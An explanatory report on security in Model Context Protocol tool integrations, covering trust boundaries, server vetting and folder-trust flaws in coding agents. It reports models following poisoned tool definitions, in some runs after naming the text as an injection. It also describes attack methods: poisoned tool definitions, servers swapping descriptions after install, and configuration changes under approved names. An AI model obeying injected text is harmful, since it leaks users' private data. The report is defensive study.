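# Trust, authorisation and traffic inspection in AI tool integrations

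## How AI applications connect to tools, and who must be trusted

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for messages between an AI application and the programs that give it tools and data. A language model on its own only produces text, so other software has to act on that text to open a file, search a mailbox or send a message. MCP gives developers a common way to build that software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024.

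Before that, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of a model with a data source. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security, call this the "M × N" integration problem. Ten AI applications and a hundred data sources could need a thousand connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each source needs to support the protocol only once, which takes a hundred and ten implementations. They also point out that, because MCP products share a standard, an attack that works against one may work against many others.

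Adoption has been fast. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July puts downloads of the maintainers' main software development kits at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure of more than 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year, and reports over 950 servers in Claude's own directory, with millions of daily users. Automated builds download the same packages repeatedly, so the download figures are a better measure of developer activity than of how many people use the kits.

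### One tool call, from request to result

A hypothetical firm of eight people manages rented homes. Its office manager uses an AI assistant on a desktop computer, connected to two servers. The document server searches the firm's folder of leases, invoices and bank details. The email server reads the firm's mailbox and sends messages from it.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the assistant is called the host. It is the application the user works in, and it runs the model, holds the connections and shows the prompts. A server is a program that offers tools to the host. A client is the part of the host that uses MCP to communicate with exactly one server, so this host contains two clients.

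Before the manager asks for anything, each client requests its server's list of tools. The server replies with a tool definition for each, consisting of a name, a plain-language description and the input format. The host merges the definitions from both servers into one list and gives it to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* provides sample code for this step.

The manager now asks the assistant to find out when the lease on 14 Mill Lane ends and to email the tenant the date. The host passes this to the model along with the tool list. The model's output names a tool, `search_documents`, and supplies the input for it. At this point nothing has happened outside the host. The host reads the output, works out which client handles that tool, asks the manager for permission if its settings call for that, and has the client send this message:

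```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_documents",
    "arguments": { "query": "lease 14 Mill Lane end date" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "office-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
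    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the format as JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for calling functions in another program. The server repeats the `id` in its reply so that the client can match the reply to the request. The `method` field gives the kind of request, here a tool call. The `params` field contains the tool's `name` and its `arguments`, which are the part the model wrote.

The `_meta` block describes the sender by giving the protocol version, the client software's name, and a list of the optional features it supports. For example, `elicitation` means the client can put a server's question to the user. The version and feature list are mandatory. The client's name is optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against basing security decisions on it, because the sender fills it in and the protocol does not verify it. The same applies to the name a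 server gives for itself.

The document server runs the search and returns a result with the same `id`, a marker that the request is complete, and a line of text with the date. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model then produces a second request, for the email server's `send_email` tool, with the tenant's address and the date among the arguments. When the email server reports success, the model writes a sentence telling the manager that the message was sent.

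### Local and remote servers

The firm's document server is local, meaning that the client starts it as a program on the manager's computer. The two exchange messages over the program's standard input and output, which the Model Context Protocol pages call the stdio transport. A local server runs with the same privileges as the client, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients warn users of this. If the manager can open the payroll folder, so can the document server, even if its description mentions only leases. A sandbox, an operating-system restriction on what a program can reach, could block that access, but someone has to set one up. A local server can also open network connections, so the data it reads may leave the computer.

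The email server is remote and runs on a software vendor's computers. The client sends it each message as a web request to a single address. This is the second of the two standard transports in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification. The server has no direct access to the manager's files, but its operator receives every argument the model writes for it and can replace the program behind the address at any time without changing anything on the firm's side.

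The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends a local server for private data to reduce leaks. This is sound only if the tools are also sandboxed, as the agency advises. Without a sandbox, a local server keeps the firm's leases from a vendor but gives a program of perhaps uncertain origin unrestricted access to the manager's computer. Gaire and colleagues relay a warning that people confuse local and remote servers and so misjudge what each can access.

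### Who can see and do what

A trust boundary is a point where information or control passes between parties that have no guarantee of each other's behaviour. The lease request crossed several of these boundaries.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whatever the host displays | Make requests; refuse a call if the host asks first |
| Model | The conversation, tool definitions and results that the host supplies | Produce text, including requests for tool calls |
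| Host | The whole conversation and all traffic with the servers | Connect servers, pass or block calls, choose what the user and the model see |
| Client | Messages to and from its one server | Send requests and hand back results |
| Server | The arguments of its own calls, its credentials and, if local, the user's files | Run the tool, return any text, act on its own with the access it holds |
| Outside service | The server's requests and the credential that comes with them | Accept or refuse according to that credential |

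The trust boundary between the user and the host application is the one people notice least. The user sees only what the host shows of a tool call, so every other safeguard depends on the host being honest. The client is part of the host application, so it can't protect the user from a dishonest host. If the model runs on its developer's computers, as most large models do, the developer also receives the conversation.

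The server can verify who is making a request only as far as a credential proves it. The client receives a result but cannot observe how the server produced it. If the email server reports that it sent one message, the client cannot check whether it sent two, because the server communicates with the email provider outside MCP. The provider receives a valid credential and a request to send mail, but not the manager's instruction, so it cannot check whether the message matches that instruction.

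A further boundary lies between the two servers. Under the architecture's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. Although the connections are separate, information can still pass between the servers because the model reads results from the document server and then writes arguments for the email server. The lease date reached the tenant this way, and a bank account number could too. The NSA similarly observes that servers with no connection to each other can still receive information that the client shares freely among them.

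### Instructions, data and the combination of tools

Whether the assistant sends a bank account number depends on what the model writes, and other people's text can influence that. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. For example, the manager might ask for a summary of the morning's post, which includes a tenant's email that asks for copies of other tenants' leases. The model may act on that request as if the manager had made it. Security engineers call an assistant in this position a confused deputy because it uses the manager's authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

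Older software has a good defence against the equivalent problem. A programmer can send a database its command and the user's input through separate channels, so that the input never runs as a command. A language model instead receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the contents of an email as one sequence of text. Hosts label the parts by origin, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions that arrive in tool results. Fewer attacks succeed as a result, but the labels are themselves input to a statistical process and do not bind the model as a rule in a program would.

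Making the model ignore everything it finds in a document would not help either. If a lease requires the agent to send notices to the tenant's solicitor, a useful assistant should take account of that. The same sentence can be a fact to act on or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants. Gaire and colleagues therefore doubt that conventional firewalls can help much, because they cannot inspect what a message means.

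The damage an injection can do depends on which tools the model has in the same session. Security writers commonly describe the dangerous case as a model with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. With all three, an outsider can use injected text to make the model fetch private data and send it away. If any one is missing, this theft fails, but an injected instruction might still cause the model to delete a file or produce a false summary.

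The letting firm's setup has all three capabilities. Its document server supplies private data, anyone in the world can put text into its mailbox, and its email server can send messages. The email server has all three by itself, since the mailbox is also private. It is also easy to overlook ways that data can leave. Any remote server receives the arguments that the model writes for it, so a malicious weather service could collect data through the "city" field. Reviewing each server on its own is therefore not enough, and a new connection can change the risk of the old ones.

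Two cases in NSA's guidance show how this happens. In the first, users of a server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave its tools blanket access to act for them. Malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. No safeguard limited the tools' permission to particular repositories or operations.

In the second, researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that was already connected to a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool definitions alone made the client expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. Prompt injection in a tool definition is called tool poisoning. The attack required no flaw in the trusted server because the assistant did not keep the two servers separate.

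The NSA recommends that organisations group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, keep those groups apart, and filter outgoing connections. The letting firm could, for example, leave the assistant that reads incoming post unconnected to the document server, or limit the email server to writing drafts for a person to send. Either restriction would remove some of the convenience that led the firm to connect the tools.

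### Consent that the protocol cannot enforce

The specification addresses these risks mainly through consent. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, hosts must obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to a server or invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. A server's statements about a tool's behaviour, such as an annotation that the tool only reads data, are considered untrusted unless the server is trusted. The overview acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves enforcement to application developers. The November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), included the same acknowledgement.

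The lease request above shows why. It has no field for consent, so the server cannot determine whether the manager read the arguments and clicked "allow", gave a standing permission last month, or uses a host that never prompts for consent. Adding a field would hardly help, since the host would fill it in.

The consent requirement for hosts is weaker than it looks. Requirement words in the specification have formal force only when capitalised, and the overview's passage on consent uses a lower-case "must". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page uses a capitalised "SHOULD" for the provision that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but "SHOULD" permits exceptions for good reason, and the page does not prescribe a design for the user's interaction. A vendor's claim that its product supports MCP therefore does not assure a buyer that the product asks before acting.

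### The July 2026 revision

Clients and servers used to begin with a handshake to exchange their versions and features. A server reached over HTTP could then issue a session identifier and keep track of earlier requests. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Every request now carries its own description in its `_meta` block, and the server must process it without relying on earlier requests. Developers had asked for this mainly to make servers easier to scale, since any copy of a server can now answer any request. Requests over HTTP also carry the method and tool name in their headers, where intermediaries can read them.

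The change also removed the risk that two conversations would share state in one server, with instructions from one influencing the other. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the MCP project, says this could happen because developers made different assumptions about what a session meant.

Some tasks still need memory from one call to the next. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed the replacement that the new version adopts. Suppose the manager wants to revise an email before sending it. The email server creates a draft and returns a handle, a short string such as `draft_8f2k`. The model passes that string as an argument when it next calls a tool to edit or send the draft. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text.

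The handle passes through the model, so it appears in the conversation and in any record of the calls, which makes the link between calls easier to follow. An outsider could also steal or guess it. Under the security guidance, servers must not treat having a handle as proof of identity, and they should tie each handle to the authenticated user who created it. The NSA warned about stolen sessions two months before the revision, and stolen handles pose a similar risk in the new design.

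The new version removes sessions, which servers could use to track which clients were making which calls. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, first ran its server without sessions, then adopted session identifiers because it could not do this tracking. In the new version, two consecutive requests need not contain anything that marks them as part of the same conversation. The specification reserves optional fields for tracing, but the host decides whether to fill them. Clients can still work with servers built for earlier versions, so an organisation may well have both designs in use.

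### Four trust decisions

The letting firm's arrangement rests on four kinds of trust decision, which it may make weeks apart and through different people.

The first decision is whether to connect a server. Connecting the document server means letting a program start on the manager's computer. Under the security guidance, a client that offers one-click set-up must show the exact command in full and wait for explicit approval. Programmers also make this decision through folder trust, when they are asked whether to trust a project folder. Agreeing allows a coding agent to load the folder's settings and start the servers defined there, which may mean launching several programs.

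The email server also needs access to the mailbox. The manager grants it through the email provider, usually using OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. This authorisation limits what the server can do in the account. The NSA distinguishes it from approval of a particular action, such as clicking "allow" when the assistant is about to email the tenant.

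When the manager refuses a request, the client does not send that request, but the server keeps its access to the mailbox. A malicious server can use that access without waiting for a request.

The fourth kind is continuing to rely on an earlier decision, which seldom involves a prompt. Each time the manager opens the assistant, the firm relies on choices it made about the servers as they were when it chose them. NSA warns that a connected server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and that users often do not learn of the change. The malicious server in the WhatsApp case was designed to do this. It presented a harmless description at installation and a malicious one after its second use.

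The person relying on a connection may not be the one who approved it. Anthropic now lets an administrator authorise a connection once for a whole organisation, and employees inherit it when they first log in. A new office manager could start work with both servers already running and nothing to prompt them to ask what either can access.

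## Judging a server before connecting it

Suppose the letting firm has not yet connected its email server. It can check six things: the publisher, the source code and its upkeep, the version, the privileges the server requests, the tools it provides, and how those tools overlap with ones already connected. Each check proves less than people tend to assume, but doing them in this order saves work, because failing to identify the publisher is reason enough to stop before paying someone to read the code.

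### The publisher

The MCP Registry is the official public list for looking up servers. It gives each server's name, description and location, but doesn't hold the programs themselves. To publish under a name that begins `io.github.alice/`, a publisher must log in to GitHub as alice. For `com.example/`, they must put a key in the domain records of example.com or in a file on its website. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name. Ordinary members could too, until the registry changed the rule to stop them overwriting the organisation's servers. For container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), the registry's *package types* page describes a further check that the image itself names the listed server.

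A listing therefore proves that the publisher controlled a certain account or domain, but not who the publisher is or what the program does. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the packages and to marketplaces that reuse its data. Under the MCP Registry's *moderation policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and the maintainers remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities. An attacker can register a plausible domain, publish under it, and point buyers to a genuine entry in the official registry, which they may mistake for evidence that someone has reviewed the server.

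A listing does not even show that a server works. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange with the client, 13.3% needed credentials, and nearly all the rest failed to start. Remote servers did about as well. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried all 9,234 remote servers listed in July and received tools from 4,838.

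Look-alike package names can also mislead users. Developers often name an MCP package by adding `-mcp` or `-mcp-server` to a product's name, and anyone can use those endings, not only the product's maker. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identifies 408 groups of packages on npm, a public software library, whose names differ only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages were maintained by different developers. Most of these developers are presumably honest, which makes an impostor hard to spot. The best remedy is to copy the exact name or address from the vendor's website.

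A web certificate has similar limits. It shows that the client reached the address it asked for, but not whether the firm should use a server at that address. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) gives the example of a valid certificate for evil.example.

### Source code and upkeep

Buyers can read a server's source code if it is public, but few do, and many look at the project's popularity instead. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, tested how well that works. Of the 21,643 servers in the registry in August, 14,353 had code available to scan. About 11% of those had at least one apparent high-severity weakness, or roughly 7.6% after correction for false alarms. The most common weakness was accepting network requests without authentication. Popularity, measured by GitHub stars, was only weakly related to a project's safety, as were recent maintenance and type of licence.

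Maintenance is still worth checking because recent activity suggests that someone will fix flaws found later, even though it does not show that a server is free of flaws now. The NSA warns that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

An automated scan shows a buyer where a server may have flaws, but doesn't confirm them. When Kraishan checked a sample of findings by hand, 56% were real. For command injection, where outside input ends up running as a command, only 17% were real.

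Scanners also miss the simpler problem of tools that don't match their descriptions. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a trading exchange, but its code placed the order directly. Another was described as converting a "local" PDF, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Four general security scanners caught between 5 and 50 of 197 mismatches that the researchers had confirmed by hand.

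A careful review can settle what a particular body of code does. It cannot show that a remote vendor runs that code.

### Version and privileges

For a local server, the firm can choose an exact version and record a content hash of the package. Docker (2025), which makes software for packaging programs in containers, ties each server it builds for its own catalogue to a specific saved version of the source code. A buyer then knows which code went into the program, and a reviewer can read that version, but the link does not show whether the code is safe.

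With a remote server, the firm has nothing comparable to keep. Publishers cannot change a version's record in the MCP Registry after publishing it, but a remote server's record contains little more than a web address. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected included tool definitions, and 4.2% of servers with more than one version had moved to a different host under the same name. The version check therefore applies to a remote server only as it was on that day, and the firm has to plan for later changes separately.

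The next thing to check is the server's privileges. A local server has the user's privileges unless it is sandboxed. A remote server requests access to an account, and the firm should compare that request with the server's task. A server that only finds messages, for example, does not need permission to delete them. This check can limit what the server does because the email provider enforces the permissions. A server with read-only access cannot send mail, even if it lists a tool for sending it.

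The permission does not restrict what the vendor does with the mail it is allowed to read. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* notes that MCP has no field for a server to state how sensitive the data it handles may be. The firm has to decide for itself whether tenants' bank details should pass through the vendor's computers.

### The tools and their annotations

A buyer can often see a remote server's tools before granting it anything. When Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists anonymously, no server that responded rejected the request for lack of a login. The list may change after login, because the Model Context Protocol specification lets a server offer different tools depending on the request's authorisation. The buyer should therefore read the list again after logging in. It should also look for tools it does not need, since a typical host gives the model every tool a server lists.

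A tool definition can include four annotations about the tool's behaviour. A Model Context Protocol post explains how a client might use each annotation and what it should assume when one is missing.

| Annotation | Question | Assumed if missing | Client's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Whether to skip confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can it destroy something rather than only add? | Yes | Whether to show a warning |
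| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes | Whether to treat its output with suspicion |

The defaults are cautious. A client that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool may delete things, do harm if called more than once, and bring in text from strangers.

Many tools have no annotations. The share was 58.8% in Afsar's sample and 26.0% in Trofimov and Novikov's much larger census. However, a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools in the census, all fully annotated. Without that publisher, the share rises to 47.2%.

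Few hosts act on the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits and finds that 39 handle an ordinary call the same way whether or not the tool is labelled destructive.

Even an accurate label can mislead. `send_email` doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so its author can fairly mark it as non-destructive, although it is the tool most likely to leak a lease. None of the four annotations can show that a tool could disclose private data. The closest is `openWorldHint`, which covers both a web search and an outgoing email.

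### What an untrusted hint is worth

The designers of MCP disagreed about annotations from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote while reviewing the proposal that annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title, and especially those describing what a tool does. As a compromise, the specification calls annotations hints, requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, and leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them.

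The case for keeping the hints depends on the client's owner knowing who wrote the server. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a company that runs its own servers behind a login. The company could write a rule that blocks open-world tools in any session that has read private data, and check the hints against other evidence. For a server found on the internet, the same hints are "informational at best".

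This answers Spahr-Summers's question about honesty, but it does less to ensure accuracy. Many of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues describe can arise without an attacker, when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description, and a company's own developers can make the same mistake.

If an unknown server falsely labels a tool destructive, the user sees an unnecessary warning, but if it falsely labels a tool read-only, the client may run it without asking for confirmation. A client can therefore let any server's hints add caution and let only known servers' hints remove it. Hosmer's rule is stricter than this and simpler to apply.

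According to the same Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust a server once the user has installed it. Anyone who persuades a user to install a server can then label a tool that deletes data as read-only, and a client that skips confirmation for tools labelled read-only will run it without asking. A separate decision about whether to believe the labels would guard against this. For real guarantees, the post recommends network controls and sandboxing.

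In Yao and colleagues' main sample, an estimated 5% of destructive tools were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. Some of these cases may reflect different definitions of "destructive", because the researchers count sending a message as destructive, while the protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive".

### Poisoned tool definitions

Tool poisoning, or hiding instructions in a tool definition, can do harm even if nobody calls the poisoned tool. A person watching the calls may see only trusted tools being used, perhaps with one changed detail, such as the recipient of an email.

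*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of this. It used 353 genuine tools from 45 live servers to build 1,348 cases. Each case combined a harmless user request with a poisoned tool definition placed among the server's real ones. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action.

Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. The most effective attacks changed a detail of a task the user wanted done, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Models rarely refused outright, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable. The attack success rate for Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0% to 41.8% when it reasoned before answering.

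Those models are now old, and newer results look different. For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios through 12 configurations. Eleven of these were agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and one was a direct connection to a model. They also planted a secret file and set up a server to record whether the file's contents reached it.

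Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs. In most of the successful runs, the evidence was a harmful call that the framework had sent, and in 12.1% of them the researchers confirmed that the secret had arrived. The two studies count success differently, so the lower average alone does not show progress.

The differences between models are more informative. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Anthropic's three newest models in the test were all below 2%, while two older ones were at 12.5% and 14.5%, so more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable. But choosing the latest model is not a reliable defence, since twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. Recognising an attack does not always prevent it either. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made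 the harmful call.

The frameworks provided almost no deliberate protection. None of them checked definitions for hidden instructions, and the four vendors that Shaikh and Montaruli contacted rejected all five reports. A scanner that looked for suspicious wording stopped 20 of the 45 scenarios but also rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

This means the letting firm needs to consider its choice of model when judging a server. It should still read the definitions, because the scenarios were the same for every model, and an attacker who tailored the text to one model might well succeed more often than the attacks measured here.

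### Overlap with connected tools

The last check is whether the new server's tool names clash with those of tools the firm already has. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search_documents`. If the host cannot tell them apart, a query about a lease may go to the wrong company. The NSA reports that attackers have used such collisions to load their own code into systems, which was possible because the systems looked up tool names in public registries or local modules with no strict rule about which source to use.

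The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients put a server identifier in front of each tool name. It warns against using the name a server gives itself, since two servers may give the same one. Clients can also refuse duplicate tool names, as the Pydantic AI framework does. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, attacks succeeded in 16.6% of runs on Pydantic AI, against 23% to 26% on most other frameworks.

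Different names do not rule out a harmful combination, such as the document server's search with the email server's sending.

### A decision on the email server

Suppose the firm's checks turn up the following.

| Check | What the firm finds | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The vendor's website gives the server's address, and the registry entry is under the same domain | How well the vendor protects its own systems |
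| Source and upkeep | The code is private; the vendor publishes dated security fixes | What the program does with the mail it reads |
| Version | The vendor updates the server whenever it likes | Whether next month's program will behave the same way |
| Privileges | The server asks to read and send mail and to change mailbox settings | How it will use them |
| Tools | Seven tools, one of which creates forwarding rules | Whether the descriptions match the code |
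| Overlap | A tool for searching attachments is also called `search_documents` | How the model will combine the two servers' tools |

The firm can reasonably connect this server if it grants access to read mail and write drafts but refuses access to mailbox settings. The manager then sends each finished draft from the ordinary email program, which takes a few seconds per message. Some providers may not offer permission to write drafts without permission to send. If so, the host should hide `send_email` from the model. This stops an injected instruction from using the tool, but the vendor could still send mail.

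The host should also hide the forwarding tool. Its author could honestly label it non-destructive because it only adds a rule, but that rule could send every future message to a stranger. The firm should have the host put its own label in front of each server's tool names. The firm knows who the vendor is but does not control the vendor's work, so the host may use the vendor's annotations to add confirmations but should not use them to remove any.

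Even with drafts, information can leave the firm, because the vendor receives the text of every search and draft. The firm needs written terms on how long the vendor keeps that text and who can read it. It should also save the tool definitions it reviewed, with the date and the approver's name, so that it can recognise later changes.

The firm should not connect the server if it requires access to mailbox settings or if the vendor will not agree to terms on the firm's data.

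## What a trust decision covers and when it expires

The letting firm saved the email server's tool definitions so that it could recognise later changes. The host also records each trust decision, so that users don't have to answer the same question repeatedly. It ties the record to a single identifier, such as a server's name, a folder's location on the disk, a publisher's identity or a content hash. While that identifier stays the same, the host proceeds without asking, however much else has changed.

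Suppose the firm also pays a freelance programmer to maintain its website. The website's files are in a shared repository, where several people make changes and download each other's changes. One file defines an MCP server that searches the site's database. When the programmer opens the project, a coding agent (an assistant that edits and runs code) reads that file and starts the server as a program on the programmer's computer.

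| Decision tied to | What brings a new decision | What passes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Server's name | A server with a new name | A different program or web address behind the old name |
| Folder path | A folder in a new place, even an identical copy | Any change to the files inside, whoever makes it |
| Publisher's identity | A different account, domain or signing key | Any new version from that publisher, or from a thief using its account |
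| Content hash | Any change to the hashed content, even an added space | Changes to files outside the hash and to programs on someone else's computer |

If an agent ties trust to a folder path, it asks again when the programmer moves the project, even though the files are the same, but not when a stranger gains the right to edit them. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, the programmer can also trust a parent folder. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, this covers every folder inside it, which would include any project the programmer downloads there later.

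Trusting a publisher's identity suits software that changes often, since the user does not have to judge each version. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes this approach for companies. According to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026), settings that a company's administrators distribute through Anthropic's servers have applied without an approval prompt since 31 October, and Claude Code refuses a stored copy that fails verification. But a publisher can become malicious or lose control of its account. The backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, came from someone with trusted access whose changes looked legitimate.

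Few of these decisions have an end date. Claude Code saves its trust decision for each folder, but according to Anthropic's security guide, the decision lasts for only one session if the user starts Claude Code in their home directory.

### Cursor: approval tied to a name

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, asked users only once to approve a project's MCP server. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* explains that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name, not its configuration. Anyone who could edit the shared configuration could therefore change the command listed under an approved name. Cursor then ran the new command with the user's privileges whenever the user opened the project, without asking again.

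The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54136 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and affected version 1.2.4 and earlier. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an attacker needed permission to change a branch the victim was using, or some other way to write files on the victim's computer. Tenable rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and reports no attacks before the researchers disclosed it.

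Cursor did not compare the configuration it was about to run with the one the user had approved. The researchers who found the flaw reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-54136* confirms that any edit to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. Cursor's release notes did not mention the flaw, so a user reading them would not have known the update was urgent.

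### Claude Code: execution before the decision

A trust dialog can also fail because the program acts before the user answers. In Claude Code versions before 1.0.111, a bug in the start-up dialog let code in a project run before the user had accepted the folder. Starting the agent in a malicious folder could therefore run the attacker's code, as MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) dates the advisory to 3 October 2025. Version 1.0.111 fixed the bug, and users with automatic updates received the fix.

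Anthropic had a related flaw to fix in Claude Code by 19 November. If the user had Yarn, a software package manager, Claude Code ran it to check its version. Yarn then loaded the project's own settings, which could run code before the user had accepted the folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes this as a way to bypass the trust dialog.

Both bugs arose while the agent was preparing to ask whether the user trusted the folder. To be safe, the agent must not start any program that might read the project's settings until it has an answer. Developers can easily break that rule by accident when they add a feature. As recently as 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed a code review command in Claude Code so that it checks folder trust before it runs Git, the program that tracks changes to a project's files.

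Anthropic treated these cases as vulnerabilities because the code ran without consent. It takes a different view of code that runs after the user accepts the folder.

### What four dialogs disclosed

*TrustFall* (Utevsky, 7 May 2026) compared the trust dialogs of four command-line coding agents. In all four, accepting the folder could start the MCP servers that the project defined. The dialogs differed in how much they disclosed.

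| Agent | Warning about MCP servers | List of the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

With trust as the default, pressing Enter once was enough. Only Gemini CLI's users could see which servers were about to start.

Claude Code's trust dialog had become less informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it had a third option that let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off. The replacement removed that option and asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It also said that Claude could read, edit and execute files "here", although a local server can reach any file the user can.

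A project could also include a settings file that approved the project's own servers. Once the user accepted the folder, Claude Code applied that file and started the servers without asking again. Utevsky contrasts this with a project setting that would turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, for which Claude Code showed a separate warning in red with "No, exit" as the default. A local server is arguably the greater risk, because its code runs as soon as the server starts, even if the model never calls its tools.

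Criminals already exploit folder trust. Microsoft has described a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects as part of a job application. Once a developer trusted a project, the code editor ran a task from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites this campaign and another case, in which three malicious software packages added commands that ran whenever Claude Code reopened an affected project.

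### Unattended runs

Companies also run coding agents on build servers, which automatically test each proposed change to a project. No dialog appears there because nobody is present to answer it. Utevsky tested Claude Code's official add-on for GitHub's build service and found that it enabled a project's MCP servers by itself. An outsider who proposed a change could therefore run a program on the build server before anyone had read the change. In Utevsky's demonstration on a test project, the program sent out the build server's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

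No one had made a trust decision about the outsider's change, so a better dialog would not have helped. Utevsky advises companies to run the agent only on changes that someone has reviewed and to keep valuable credentials off the machines where it runs.

### What vendors have changed since

By November 2026, Claude Code's documentation described an approval prompt for a project's servers, separate from the prompt to trust the folder. Claude Code ignores approvals that come with the repository until the user trusts the folder. It then accepts them, so by Anthropic's description a project can still approve its own servers. In most unattended runs and cloud sessions, Claude Code loads the project's servers without prompting the user. Users can block particular servers by name or exclude the project's settings.

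Google's guide, as of August, describes a fuller dialog than the one Utevsky tested. The dialog lists the project's commands, servers and skills, any hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), and any settings that override the user's own. It also flags dangerous settings, such as one that disables the sandbox. But folder trust is off by default in Gemini CLI, so users don't see the dialog unless they have turned it on.

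In unattended runs with folder trust switched on, Google's Gemini CLI stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless the operator has explicitly chosen to trust it. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Google changed its trust model for these runs after researchers demonstrated a flaw with the maximum severity rating of 10.0.

A company using Claude Code can avoid relying on each programmer's choice, because administrators can turn off self-approval on every machine through central settings that a project cannot override. Few companies seem to do this. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI, the firm that published Utevsky's research, said the firm had not often seen such a configuration.

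### Should trust in a folder persist?

In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported the same behaviour to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its researchers trusted a project, changed its MCP configuration and reopened it in each company's coding agent. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the new command without prompting the user. This was close to the flaw that Cursor had fixed the previous summer, but all three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability, and Google labelled it "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

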